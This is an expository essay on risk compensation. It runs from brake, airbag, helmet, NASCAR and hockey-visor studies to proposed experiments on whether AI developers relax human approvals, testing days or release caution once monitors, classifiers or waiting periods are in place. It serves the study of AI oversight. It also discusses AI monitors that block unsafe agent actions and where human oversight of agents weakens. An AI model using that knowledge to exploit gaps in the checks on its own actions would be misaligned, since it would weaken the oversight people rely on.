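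In the early 1980s, some cabs in a Munich fleet had anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard. The others had ordinary brakes. For *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, researchers randomly assigned drivers to the two kinds of cab to test Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, which implies that better brakes will not reduce accidents in the long run.

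According to Wilde's account of the study, the company's cabs had 747 accidents from 1981 to 1983. Cabs with anti-lock brakes had a slightly but not significantly higher accident rate. They had somewhat fewer accidents that were the cab driver's fault but more that were someone else's.

To study how the drivers behaved in 1985 and 1986, the researchers hid accelerometers in 20 cabs, half of them with anti-lock brakes. Drivers in that half braked very hard more often. Observers also posed as passengers on 113 trips without knowing which brakes each cab had. On these trips, drivers with anti-lock brakes took bends more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and had more near-collisions. The researchers identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

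This looks like complete compensation, but the accident figures are too imprecise to establish it. Even if each type of cab had half of the 747 accidents, chance could make the two rates differ by about 15%. If anti-lock brakes would have prevented 10% of accidents had driving stayed the same, these figures could not be used to reliably distinguish an offset ratio of 1 from 0.

The extra accidents that were someone else's fault may also have happened because the cabs stopped in a shorter distance, giving drivers behind them less time to react, rather than because the cab drivers were careless. On wet American roads, cars with anti-lock brakes were about 32% less likely to run into the vehicle ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. The brakes could therefore replace one type of accident with another even if the drivers who had them didn't drive differently.

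The hard braking is ambiguous too, because drivers with ordinary brakes have good reason to avoid braking hard enough to skid. The observers' findings are better evidence that driving changed. But they date from at least two years after the main accident data, so they can't show that careless driving had cancelled the benefit of the brakes in 1981. Taxi drivers also earn more by finishing trips quickly, so they may compensate more than other people. Measurements on American roads found no significant difference in speed between cars with and without anti-lock brakes.

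Wilde also reports that accidents fell sharply in a fourth year, after the company made drivers pay part of the repair costs and threatened to dismiss those with very bad records. Wilde's theory would explain this as drivers accepting less risk. But drivers who pay for repairs also have a reason not to report small dents.

### When drivers choose their own safety devices

Outside such experiments, people usually choose their own cars. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) compared taxis in Oslo and found that drivers with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle ahead more closely, while drivers with airbags did not. That fits the idea that drivers respond to devices they can feel working. But the taxis weren't randomly assigned, so impatient drivers may have preferred cars with better brakes.

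Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, tried to solve this problem by modelling drivers' choice of car as well as their accidents. They combined a survey with official accident records for 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, when the government did not yet require airbags in new cars. During those years, 271 of the drivers switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with anti-lock brakes.

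The model jointly estimated each driver's chances of having each device and of having an accident, and allowed unobserved traits such as caution to affect both. Its instrumental variables were insurance discounts for the devices and whether the driver had owned another car with the same device. The second is doubtful because someone who keeps buying cars with airbags may well be more careful than average.

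Winston and colleagues found that safety-conscious drivers were more likely to buy the devices, although the German insurance figures on anti-lock brakes might suggest the opposite. In a simple comparison of accident rates, some of the benefit of careful driving would therefore look like a benefit of the devices. In the full model, neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. The researchers concluded that drivers had traded the added safety for faster trips, although the study had no data on speed.

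The study's wide margin of error makes this conclusion hard to accept. Its sample included 646 accidents, but only 16 caused an evident injury or worse. Airbags were estimated to reduce the chance of such an injury by about 20%, with a standard error of 25 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 69% reduction to a 29% increase.

The researchers compared the 20% with a government prediction of up to 40%, which implies an offset ratio of 0.5, with a margin of error from −0.7 to 1.7. But elsewhere in the paper they give the prediction as 20% for injuries and up to 40% for deaths. If 20% is the right comparison, the offset ratio is 0 and the airbags worked as well as predicted. The data are compatible with drivers compensating completely, not compensating, or driving more carefully, as the researchers partly acknowledge in a footnote.

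### What crash tests, police reports and state totals can identify

Twenty years later, two of the same economists, Maheshri and Winston (2026), argued in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research* that most research on car safety cannot identify cause and effect, because it ignores how drivers decide what risks to take.

Crash tests and simulators let researchers control the conditions, but nobody in them can lose their life or money. Careful crash tests suggested that seat belts reduce the risk of dying by 45%. That figure doesn't account for any drivers who set off in a snowstorm because the belt makes the trip feel safe.

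Police reports cover real drivers, but only those who crashed. A driver's chance of dying on the road is the chance of crashing multiplied by the chance of dying in a crash, and a researcher can estimate only the second from police reports. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 unbelted drivers crash and 2% of those die, or 0.20 deaths per 1,000 drivers. Belts halve the risk of dying in a crash to 1% but make drivers less careful, so 12 in 1,000 crash and deaths fall by 40%, to 0.12 per 1,000. A researcher with only police reports would find a 50% fall and no sign of compensation, although the offset ratio is 0.2.

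State totals include everyone who drove without crashing, so researchers can use them to estimate a law's overall effect, as Cohen and Einav did. But researchers can't use the totals to estimate how a device affects teenagers, for example, unless the state publishes separate figures for that age group.

Maheshri and Winston report that studies using crash tests or police reports estimate that belts reduce deaths by 40% to 60%, while studies using state totals find a reduction of about 10%. They attribute the gap to bias in the first two methods, but some of it may arise because the studies measure different things. If a law persuades an extra 22% of drivers to wear belts, and belts cut each wearer's risk by 45%, deaths fall by only about 10% (0.22 × 45%) even if nobody compensates by driving less carefully.

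Crash tests are useful to anyone who wants to estimate an offset ratio, so the economists are too harsh when they also dismiss the defence that the tests still help engineers. A crash test holds behaviour fixed, as the definition of a direct effect requires. The result is misleading only if someone treats it as the total effect. Sandbox tests of an AI safeguard are useful for the same reason and have the same limit. A collection of AI incidents is more like a stack of police reports, because it leaves out the times a developer took a risk and no harm followed.

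Maheshri and Winston also doubt that anyone who studies individual crashes can find a good instrumental variable, because a driver's temperament affects nearly everything that might serve as one. The Washington State study avoided the problem with police reports because its sample included drivers who had not crashed. But the doubt about instruments also applies to the car-ownership history the study relied on.

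### Cyclists and roofers

A crossover experiment tests each person with and without the protection, which avoids comparing different people. In *Risk Compensation and Bicycle Helmets*, Phillips, Fyhri and Sagberg (2011) asked 35 volunteers to cycle 0.4 kilometres downhill, once with a helmet and once without. Those who normally wore a helmet rode more slowly without it and said they felt more at risk, while those who normally rode without one showed no change in speed or perceived risk.

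The regular wearers may have been compensating for the helmet, or they may just have felt uneasy without something they were used to. The result suggests that taking protection away from people who rely on it doesn't test the same thing as giving it to people who have never had it. A helmet law gives protection to new wearers, and one short ride can't show whether they would speed up after a few months. Similarly, an AI developer may slow down when a classifier it trusts fails, yet not speed up immediately when it first installs one.

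Other researchers have simulated dangerous work. Hasanzadeh, de la Garza and Geller (2020), in *Latent Effect of Safety Interventions*, had people lay shingles on a real section of sloping roof while a headset made it look as if they were high above the ground. Participants went closer to the edge and leaned over it more when the researchers gave them more fall protection.

Nobody could fall from that roof, and if participants were never really afraid, adding protection could not make them feel much safer. The experiment would then underestimate compensation. But participants may also have taken more chances than they would at a real height, or guessed what the researchers were looking for, and either could make the experiment overestimate it. Because the direction of the bias is hard to predict, an experiment like this is better at showing how people compensate than at measuring how much.

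### Why people have to know they are protected

In drug trials, researchers usually hide who received the real drug so that patients' expectations don't affect the results. A study of risk compensation, however, measures how people's expectations change their behavior. Drivers who don't know they have better brakes have no reason to follow the car in front more closely, so a blinded trial would measure the brakes' direct effect but miss the compensation.

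The table shows how researchers could measure both by separating whether people have a safeguard from whether they believe they have it. The figures are accidents per thousand imaginary drivers.

| Actual brakes | Driver believes they are ordinary | Driver believes they are anti-lock |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 110 |
| Anti-lock | 80 | 88 |

The first column shows the direct effect, 20 fewer accidents. When drivers know which brakes they have, anti-lock brakes lead to 12 fewer accidents than ordinary ones, which is the actual reduction. The offset ratio is therefore 1 − 12 ÷ 20, or 0.4. The top right cell shows the danger of false confidence, so no responsible researcher would create that condition on a public road.

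Researchers can still hide other things. In Munich, the drivers could learn which brakes they had, but they did not know about the accelerometers, and the observers did not know which cabs had which brakes. Similarly, in an experiment at an AI developer, the people deciding how much risk to take must know about the safeguard, but the people judging the results should not know who had it.

### A monitor introduced in random order

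A developer rarely gives a new safeguard to every team on the same day, because engineers need time to connect it to each team's systems. The developer could choose the order by lottery. Every team would eventually get the safeguard, and the teams still waiting would serve as the comparison group.

Suppose a company has built a monitor that blocks dangerous actions by AI agents, such as deleting data or using passwords without permission. Until now, its teams have relied mostly on people to approve the agents' actions. The experiment would estimate *the effect of the monitor on unsafe agent actions, as decided by the leaders of product teams, over 32 weeks, compared with the same teams without it*.

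The company picks 24 teams that use agents heavily. Before the lottery, it sorts them by how much freedom they already give their agents, so that each of the three groups gets a similar mix of bold and cautious teams. The monitor starts in "shadow mode", in which it records what it would have blocked but blocks nothing, and the team doesn't know it is running. When the monitor starts blocking, the team gets a briefing on how well it works.

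| Weeks | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | Shadow | Shadow | Shadow |
| 9–16 | Live | Shadow | Shadow |
| 17–24 | Live | Live | Shadow |
| 25–32 | Live | Live | Live |

The main outcome is the number of unsafe actions that take effect each week. It must be a total rather than a rate per agent, because a team may compensate by running more agents. The monitor misses some unsafe actions, so reviewers who don't know which group a team is in should also examine a random sample of agent logs from every team. The company should also record what share of actions a person approved, because teams are most likely to compensate by dropping those approvals.

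Suppose agents in each group at first attempt 10 unsafe actions a week, and shadow mode shows that the monitor would stop 60% of them. In weeks 9 to 16, attempts in group A rise to 18 a week, because its teams trust the monitor and stop approving actions by hand. Attempts also rise in groups B and C, to 12 a week, because the company has introduced a more capable model. The monitor stops 60% of the 18 attempts in group A, so 7.2 a week take effect.

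Groups B and C show that group A would have had 12 unsafe actions without the monitor. The direct effect is 60% of 12, or 7.2 fewer. Group A actually had 7.2 unsafe actions with the monitor, so the actual reduction is 12 − 7.2, or 4.8. The offset ratio is 1 − 4.8 ÷ 7.2, or about 0.33. Someone who compared only group A before and after would have got about 0.53, because they would have attributed the new model's effect to the teams.

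With 24 teams, the result would be rough. If the change in attempts typically varies between teams by about half the average level, comparing eight live teams with sixteen waiting ones gives a margin of error of around 42%. The rise from 12 to 18, an increase of 50%, would be just large enough to detect, but a 20% rise would not. The approval records should give a clearer result, since every team makes many approval decisions each week.

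The company should fix the outcomes, the calculation and a rule for ending the experiment in advance. For example, it could switch on the monitor everywhere if shadow mode records an action that could have caused serious harm. The design is acceptable only where the engineers could not have connected all 24 teams at once, because a study should not delay a rollout that could happen faster.

Someone outside the company should randomly choose who gets the safeguard and hold the records. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that METR, SecureBio and Accenture already have evaluators inside Anthropic with "employee-like access". Dario Amodei includes embedded evaluators among the principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), so other companies may have to admit them too.

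A developer could add a new misuse classifier to its customer-facing products in random order. The products would have to be separate enough that a blocked user couldn't switch to another one. Researchers would then measure how much each product team relaxed its other restrictions.

### Exercises for people who review releases

A few people, not product teams, decide when to release a frontier model. They do so only several times a year, which is too seldom for assigning safeguards by lottery to work well. Researchers could instead give experienced reviewers realistic files on imaginary models and vary the information about safeguards.

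The test should vary whether a model has a safeguard while keeping the remaining risk the same. Simply adding a safeguard to a file would not reveal much, because a reviewer who follows the safety framework should be readier to approve a safer model. One file could describe a model with no special safeguards and a 2% chance per year of enabling a serious attack. Another could describe a model with a 10% chance, which a classifier reduces to 2%. If reviewers approve the first model 40% of the time and the second 60%, the presence of a safeguard has made them more willing to accept the same risk.

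Each reviewer should see several files of both kinds in random order, just as each cyclist rode both with and without a helmet. Researchers could then split the results by whether the reviewer's own company routinely uses such classifiers. They should ask for more than a yes-or-no decision, because a reviewer may compensate by requesting fewer days of testing or by allowing internal use sooner. Some files could overstate how well a classifier works. This would be dangerous in a real review but does no harm in an exercise, as long as the researchers explain it afterwards.

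### Trial waiting periods

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors, to stop the new model from immediately speeding up work on the next one. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days and said the company might lengthen the wait over time. Johnson describes the wait as something Anthropic will experiment with, which makes it a promising candidate for a real experiment.

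Staff could cancel the benefit of a wait by working faster once it ends. Suppose a research team runs 60 experiments a week with the old model and could run 100 with the new one. A 14-day wait means 80 fewer experiments. If the team saves up its ideas and then runs 120 a week for four weeks, it makes up all 80 within six weeks of the model becoming available. Measured in experiments, the offset ratio is 1, although the company still gained two weeks to find problems before the new model could act on them.

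Managers might also compensate by cutting tests they would otherwise have run before internal use, reasoning that the wait already provides protection. Fourteen calendar days contain only about 10 working days, half the number given as appropriate in the European Union's code. A study should therefore count all days of testing, not just those during the wait.

If Anthropic lengthens the wait only for models it is worried about, how dangerous a model is will again confound the comparison. It could instead set a minimum wait for each model based on its test results, then draw lots to decide whether to add, say, another two or four weeks. Nobody would get less protection than the minimum. The company could publish the rule in advance and let the embedded evaluators draw the lots.

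Such an experiment would be slow. Even a company that finishes a new model every month would have only 12 results after a year, each from a different stage of AI progress. Randomising the wait across research teams would give more results, but the teams all contribute to the same next model. A team that still had to wait could build on discoveries that other teams had made with the new model, so the experiment might measure how work moves between teams rather than how much the wait slows it down.

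### What could defeat these experiments

Assigning a safeguard by lottery within one company makes comparisons there fair, but comparisons between companies can still mislead because cautious developers are likely to adopt safeguards first, just as safety-conscious drivers bought airbags first. Suppose a cautious developer has 4 unsafe agent actions a week and a careless one has 12. The cautious developer installs a monitor, becomes less careful, and ends up with 5. Comparing the two developers would make the monitor seem helpful, even though it led to one more unsafe action a week.

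Companies that agree to run a lottery are probably unusual, and their results may not apply to companies that refuse. Within a company, teams may try to leave their assigned group, for example by asking for the monitor early because they are nervous about their agents. Researchers should still count every team in the group the lottery assigned it to, because moving nervous teams to the "live" group would bring back self-selection.

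Teams in groups B and C may soon hear about the monitor from colleagues. If they assume that it already covers them, they may drop their manual approvals too. In the earlier example, their unsafe attempts might rise to 15 instead of 12. The researchers would then calculate a direct effect of 9 and a reduction of 7.8, which gives an offset ratio of only 0.13 instead of 0.33. Worse, the waiting teams would be taking more risk with nothing to block their unsafe attempts. Randomly assigning whole departments would reduce this spread of information but leave fewer units to compare. After the experiment, the researchers can ask the waiting teams what they had heard about the monitor.

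People also behave better when they know someone is watching. Maheshri and Winston raise this objection to studies that put cameras in cars, and add that the most dangerous drivers are unlikely to agree to constant filming. Staff at an AI company might keep approving every action by hand for as long as they remember the study. Using ordinary system logs helps because staff see nothing new, but secretly experimenting on employees would be wrong. The company could get their consent to a year of unannounced comparisons, so they would know that studies take place but not which decisions researchers are examining.

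The exercises for reviewers have the same weakness as the virtual roof. A reviewer loses nothing by rejecting an imaginary model, but delaying a real one can cost a company billions and give its rivals time to catch up. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and within weeks its shares had fallen below their initial price of $83, so its leaders know how disappointed investors can react. Reviewers may be stricter in the exercise than in real life, and the safeguards may influence them less when no one is impatient to release the model.

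Researchers could check this by including disguised files from past releases and comparing the reviewers' answers with the company's actual decisions. They could also collect a little evidence from real decisions. For example, each member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could write down a provisional verdict and the number of days of further testing they want, first after reading the report on a model's capabilities and again after reading the one on its safeguards. Their answers are supposed to change somewhat under the safety framework, but if members regularly gave up more testing than the safeguards justified, that would be evidence of risk compensation in real release decisions.

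## Watching competitors after a rule change

An experiment inside one company can't show how its rivals would react. Researchers can study competitors in sport, because leagues often require all of them to use a safety device from a known date. Leagues also keep detailed records, so researchers can count accidents separately from injuries. This helps because a protective device usually makes each accident less harmful, but if competitors compensate by taking more risks, the number of accidents tends to rise.

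### Two studies of NASCAR

Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, studied race and accident records from NASCAR, the leading American stock car racing organisation, for 1972 to 1993, a period of major safety advances. In Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), Sobel said that racing let them follow the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather, which is very hard to do with ordinary motorists.

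Sobel and Nesbit measured NASCAR drivers' recklessness by accidents and cautions, which are periods when officials slow the race because the track is dangerous. A 10% improvement in safety led to about 2% more reckless driving, according to Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015). Sobel and Nesbit also looked separately at five drivers with long careers, including Richard Petty. These drivers had more accidents as their cars became safer, so reckless newcomers can't be the whole explanation for the increase.

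We can turn this into a rough offset ratio by assuming that a 10% safer car means a 10% lower chance of injury in each accident, and that 2% more recklessness means 2% more accidents. Injuries then fall to 1.02 × 0.90, or 91.8% of their earlier level. This is an 8.2% reduction, compared with 10% from the direct effect alone, so the offset ratio is about 0.18.

In October 2001, NASCAR began requiring drivers to wear a head-and-neck restraint, such as the HANS device, which stops the head from snapping forward in a crash. Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, compared races and found that the rule led to more accidents and more danger to spectators and pit crews. In a passage that Econlib quotes, they add that the restraint almost completely eliminated serious injuries to drivers. The offset ratio for those injuries must therefore be close to 0, however many more accidents there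 were. But the restraint didn't protect pit crews, so for them the extra accidents only added risk.

The date of the rule doesn't show when most drivers gained this protection. RGA's *NASCAR Safety Improvements Save Lives* reports that only seven of 43 drivers wore the HANS device at Daytona in February 2001. Dale Earnhardt, one of the sport's biggest stars, died in that race. The Washington Times (2001) reported that by the last race before the rule, only nine drivers had no restraint of any kind. Most drivers had therefore changed their equipment voluntarily, at a time when Earnhardt's death had also made them think about danger.

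Other changes followed quickly. NASCAR's *A legacy of safety* lists softer track barriers, which arrived between 2002 and 2005, and the "free pass" of 2003, which lets one driver who has fallen behind regain a lap during a caution. The barriers may have encouraged risk-taking too, and the free pass changed what drivers could gain from a caution. Anyone who simply compared seasons before and after 2001 would attribute the effects of all these changes to the restraint.

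Chong and Restrepo (2017), in *Regulatory Protective Measures and Risky Behavior*, criticise both NASCAR studies for using imperfect measures of risk-taking and for being unable to account for trends in racing accidents. For example, if races were becoming closer, accidents would have risen without any new safety device. Unfamiliar equipment can also cause accidents. Jayski's *Study* (2007) reports that Sobel and Nesbit predicted a new, safer NASCAR car would raise the accident rate even after drivers had learned to handle it, so a test of that prediction has to leave out the learning period.

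### Hockey players who had to wear visors

Chong and Restrepo found a better comparison in ice hockey. A visor is a clear shield that protects a player's eyes and face. From 2001 to 2006, players in the National Hockey League (NHL) could choose whether to wear one, but many European, minor and junior leagues required one. Of the 833 players in the study, 268 always wore a visor and 565 wore one only when they had to.

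The study measured aggression by penalty minutes, the time a player has to spend off the ice for offences such as tripping, elbowing or charging an opponent. The table shows the average per game.

| Players | NHL, visors optional | Leagues requiring visors | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wore a visor | 0.64 | 1.16 | +0.52 |
| Wore one only when required | 0.93 | 1.60 | +0.67 |

Both groups received more penalties outside the NHL, perhaps because referees there were stricter. But only the second group had to put on a visor when they changed leagues, and their penalties rose by 0.15 minutes more than the first group's. After adjusting for differences between players, leagues and seasons, Chong and Restrepo estimated that wearing a visor added 0.19 penalty minutes a game, about 17% of the average.

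A second test was possible because the NHL cancelled its 2004 season over a pay dispute, and many players temporarily joined leagues that required visors. In a sample of 236 players, having to wear a visor added 0.44 penalty minutes a game, compared with an average of 0.81. The gap between the two groups disappeared when they returned to the NHL, so a gradual trend is an unlikely explanation. The estimate is rough, with a margin of error from about 0.2 to 0.7.

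The main threat to the study is that aggressive players may react differently to a change of league, whether or not they wear a visor. When Chong and Restrepo allowed for this, the estimate for all players fell to 0.10, while the estimate for the cancelled season fell only to 0.36. They also found that when players moved between leagues that all required visors, the two groups' penalties changed by nearly the same amount, as expected if the visor caused the earlier difference.

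The number of penalties also depends on how closely officials watch. *Learning to play nice* (2005) examined an NHL experiment with a second referee and concluded that, in the short term, the extra referee mainly affected how many offences officials caught, not how individual players behaved. Counts of AI incidents have the same problem, since a developer with better monitoring will find more incidents.

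Penalty minutes also don't give an offset ratio, because they don't measure injuries. Imagine a league with 100 injuries a season, 4 of them to the eyes, and visors that prevent 3 of those 4. If more aggressive play then raised other injuries by just over 3%, from 96 to 99, the total would return to 100 and the offset ratio would be 1. Someone who counted only eye injuries would see them fall from 4 to 1 and miss the increase in other injuries.

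### When athletes choose their own protection

Most skiers decide for themselves whether to wear a helmet, and studies disagree on whether those who do take more risks. Mother Jones' *Does Wearing a Helmet Make Us Less Safe?* (2016) describes a study from the winter of 2002–2003 in which researchers used a speed radar and found that skiers with helmets went about three miles an hour faster. In a 2003 survey of 1,779 skiers and snowboarders, however, helmet wearers reported going more slowly and challenging themselves less. In measurements in Austria, risk-takers were faster than cautious people, but helmets made no difference to the speed of either group.

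All three results could occur even if helmets never changed anyone's behaviour. Some people buy a helmet because they ski fast, and others because they are nervous. The average helmet wearer will be faster than other skiers at a resort where most wearers are fast skiers, and slower at one where most are nervous.

Chong and Restrepo concluded that visors make NHL players more aggressive, based on how reluctant players behaved once they were required to wear them. Simply comparing players who wore visors with those who didn't would have suggested the opposite, because visor wearers received about 30% fewer penalty minutes.

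Even a compulsory rule can leave many people free to choose. In 2013 the NHL required visors for new players but exempted experienced ones. The Hockey News reports that 75% of players already wore one before the rule, and 86% did two years later. The Toronto Maple Leafs had the largest single-year increase in visor use, and their penalties fell. But two of their enforcers, players known mainly for fighting, had left the team, which may explain the fall. A study of AI developers could similarly misjudge the effect of a new safeguard if a reckless company left the market just as the safeguard was introduced.

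### Why competition may increase compensation

A small advantage can decide a contest. When a car averaging 152.5 miles an hour finishes a 500-mile race, one averaging 150 is still more than 8 miles behind. Frick and Humphreys (2011), in *Prize Structure and Performance*, studied about 1,100 NASCAR races and found that a wider spread of prizes raised the winner's average speed by about 2.5 miles an hour. If drivers take more risk for a bigger prize, they may also take more when a crash becomes less likely to injure them. If they all do, their chances of winning may be no better than before.

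But a crash can also make a driver lose the race, and a restraint doesn't prevent that. This may help explain why the offset ratio in NASCAR was only about 0.18. The ratio seems to have been much higher in Formula One. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that safety changes from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, which is an offset ratio of about 1. So we can't predict how much people will compensate just from knowing that they are competing.

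AI developers also gain from being ahead, because the company with the best model attracts customers, investors and staff. Several companies can sell models at once, so a developer probably loses less by finishing second than a racing driver does. But drivers risk their own lives, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on outsiders, like the spectators and pit crews at a race. Developers therefore have less reason than drivers to hold back.

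### A panel of AI developers

To copy the hockey study, a researcher would need a safeguard that the whole industry has to use from about the same date. Imagine that six developers agree to run the same monitor on their AI agents from 1 March. Three already use an equivalent monitor, like the players who always wore visors, and three have to add one. The researcher records every model the six developers release in the two years before and the two years after, and breaks each outcome into three parts:

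outcome = developer's usual level + industry-wide change + effect of newly adding the monitor

The first part accounts for lasting differences between companies, such as one company always testing for longer than the others. The second accounts for anything that affects all six companies equally, such as better chips. The table shows made-up figures for the number of days between the end of training and internal deployment.

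| Developers | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already had a monitor | 40 | 32 | −8 |
| Had to add one | 40 | 24 | −16 |

The monitor seems to have shortened the wait by 8 days. The researcher should use the day each company switched the monitor on, because some may install it early, as most NASCAR drivers did with their restraints. The first few weeks may also be unusual while engineers learn to use the monitor.

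Chong and Restrepo had 8,053 records, each covering one player in one season. Six developers with four releases a year would provide only 96 releases in four years, and releases from the same company have a lot in common. There are also only 20 ways to choose three developers out of six, so even if the three new adopters shortened their waits more than all the others, that would happen by chance one time in 20.

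### More incidents, less harm in each

ABC News' *Crashing Lessons From NASCAR* reported that accidents had become more common over five years, yet nobody had died in 3,000 crashes. At the rate ABC gives for American highways, 3,000 crashes would kill about 15 people. To look for the same pattern in AI, a study has to separately record the number of releases, the number of incidents and the harm from each incident. The table gives an imaginary example in which a safeguard halves the harm from each incident and developers respond by releasing more models.

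| Per year | Before | After, if behaviour had not changed | After, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| Incidents per release | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average harm per incident | $5 million | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Total harm | $200 million | $100 million | $130 million |

The direct effect is a $100 million reduction in harm, but the actual reduction is $70 million, so the offset ratio is 0.3. The number of incidents rose from 40 to 52, so someone who looked only at that number would think the safeguard had failed.

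Better monitoring can produce this pattern even if nothing else has changed. If a new monitor uncovers 40 harmless incidents that nobody would have noticed before, the count rises from 40 to 80 and the average harm halves. Counting only incidents above a fixed level of harm, such as $1 million, would avoid most of this problem.

Average harm can also fall while the most important risk, that of a catastrophe, rises. Suppose every incident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, and the safeguard reduces only ordinary harm. If there are 52 incidents a year instead of 40, the yearly chance of a catastrophe rises from about 4% to about 5%. A fall in average harm is much less reassuring for AI than for racing, because a racing crash can kill only so many people and an AI incident has no such obvious limit.

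### When one developer's choice changes another's

The comparison in the panel works only if a safeguard at one developer doesn't change how its rivals behave. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference. Interference may affect the sports studies too, because a reckless driver can cause a careful one to crash, and a hockey player may retaliate after a hard hit. If the players who always wore visors retaliated against newly aggressive opponents, their penalties rose too, and Chong and Restrepo underestimated the effect.

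Interference could easily explain the numbers in the panel. Suppose the monitor alone would make the three new adopters cut their wait by 12 days, and each group also matches half of any cut by the other. The new adopters then cut their wait by 16 days (12 plus half of 8), and their rivals cut theirs by 8 (half of 16). Comparing the two groups gives an effect of 8 days, half the real change among the new adopters, because the comparison treats the rivals' cut as something that would have happened anyway.

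If all six developers had been new adopters, each group would have cut 24 days, or 12 plus half of 24. The comparison would therefore give only a third of the effect of introducing the monitor across the industry.

The comparison can also overstate the effect, because a developer that sees a rival pull ahead may give up on being first and spend longer on testing. If each group slowed down by half as many days as the other sped up, the new adopters would still cut 16 days, but their rivals would add 8. The comparison would then give a difference of 24 days.

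### Safety frameworks that refer to rivals

Some developers have written this kind of response into their policies. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI policy brief, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) indicated that they compare their risks with those of rivals' models. Under such a policy, a developer could weaken its safeguards if a rival's similarly capable model had weaker ones.

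The clauses differ a lot. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that a rival has released or developed such a model, announce any change publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Under its clause, Google DeepMind may adjust its security levels if a model is no more capable than public models with weaker security. Microsoft and Amazon refer more generally to what people could already do with existing tools. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* notes that its promise to delay now depends on having "a significant lead".

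Anthropic and OpenAI argued that matching a rival would add little to the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt this, partly because a developer can't easily check how good a rival's safeguards are. Harm from bad health advice also grows with the number of people who use unsafe models, even if one such model is already on the market. The total risk of misuse would stay the same only if criminals knew about the rival's model, could easily switch to it and gained nothing from using both.

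Under these clauses, a developer may weaken its safeguards because a rival did, even though it has received no new protection itself. A researcher could mistake this for risk compensation. An industry-wide improvement should have the opposite effect, because it removes the excuse that a rival is less careful. Developers might then become stricter, and the offset ratio could fall below 0.

Small increases in risk are especially hard to detect, and Williams and colleagues warn that many of them could add up unnoticed. If each of six developers in turn accepted 5% more risk than the last, the sixth would be accepting 34% more than the original level. Once the others had caught up with the sixth, researchers using the panel would see no difference between developers and would count the whole increase as an industry-wide change. OpenAI would stop this escalation if it kept its promise to stay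 more protective than its rival. Its promise to announce any change would also give researchers a date for that change.

### Allowing for rivals' responses

One remedy is to measure total harm across the whole industry before and after a safeguard is introduced. Rivals' responses then count as part of the effect instead of biasing the comparison. But there is only one AI industry, so the researcher has to estimate what would have happened without the safeguard, as Peltzman did for American roads. Several safeguards introduced at different times would help, because a similar rise in releases after each one is less likely to be a coincidence, though they would need to be further apart than NASCAR's changes were.

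Another remedy is to estimate how strongly developers respond to one another. Let r be the share of a rival's speed-up that a developer matches. In the panel example, the effect of giving the monitor to everyone is

industry-wide effect = measured difference × (1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)

With a measured difference of 8 days and r = 0.5, this gives the correct answer of 24 days. If the researcher knows only that r is between 0.3 and 0.7, the answer could be anything from 15 to 45 days, so a rough guess at r isn't good enough.

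Estimating r is difficult because rivals respond to each other at the same time and cheaper computing power can speed up all of them at once. A researcher would need an event that delayed one developer for a reason unrelated to safety, such as a fire at a data centre, to see whether its rivals then took longer over their own models. The government restrictions that held back Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 are less suitable because they affected two leading developers, and other companies may have slowed down in expectation of the same treatment.

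## Studying whole organisations

Drivers and hockey players decide for themselves how much risk to take, but in a company, one person may approve a dangerous task, another may carry it out and a third may pay for the damage. A new protection can therefore make some people less careful and others more careful. Economists have studied this in workplaces for decades, mostly by looking at insurance laws and safety inspections.

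Insurance changes who pays for accidents. Unlike a brake or a visor, it has no direct effect on how likely or harmful they are, so there is no offset ratio to calculate. But insured people may take less care, which economists call moral hazard. This is simpler to study than the response to a brake or a visor, because any real change in accidents after an insurance law must come from changed behaviour. It is still hard to tell a real change from a change in reporting.

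### Coal mines and factories

In the early 1900s, injured American workers usually had to show that their employer had been negligent before they could get any money. Between 1911 and 1921, 43 states adopted workers' compensation, which makes employers pay for injuries at work whoever was at fault. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, calculate that the family of a worker who died in an accident could previously expect about half a year's earnings. Under the new laws, families in most states received the equivalent of two to eight years' earnings.

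Workers' compensation gave employers more to lose from an accident and workers less, so accidents could have risen or fallen. Fishback studied coal mining deaths in 23 states from 1903 to 1930, using the fact that states changed their laws in different years. The study adjusted for mine safety rules, coal prices, cutting machines and strikes. Workers' compensation was associated with a 28% higher death rate. Earlier laws that only made it easier to sue employers were associated with a 20% higher rate, or one more death a year for every 965 miners. Another economist, Buffum, assembled a separate sample and found increases of 19% and 25%, respectively.

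Mine owners paid many miners by the ton, so a miner who put off propping up the roof could load more coal and earn more. If a roof fall injured him, he would probably have received little or no compensation under the old law, because the owner could blame his carelessness. Under the new law he could count on some.

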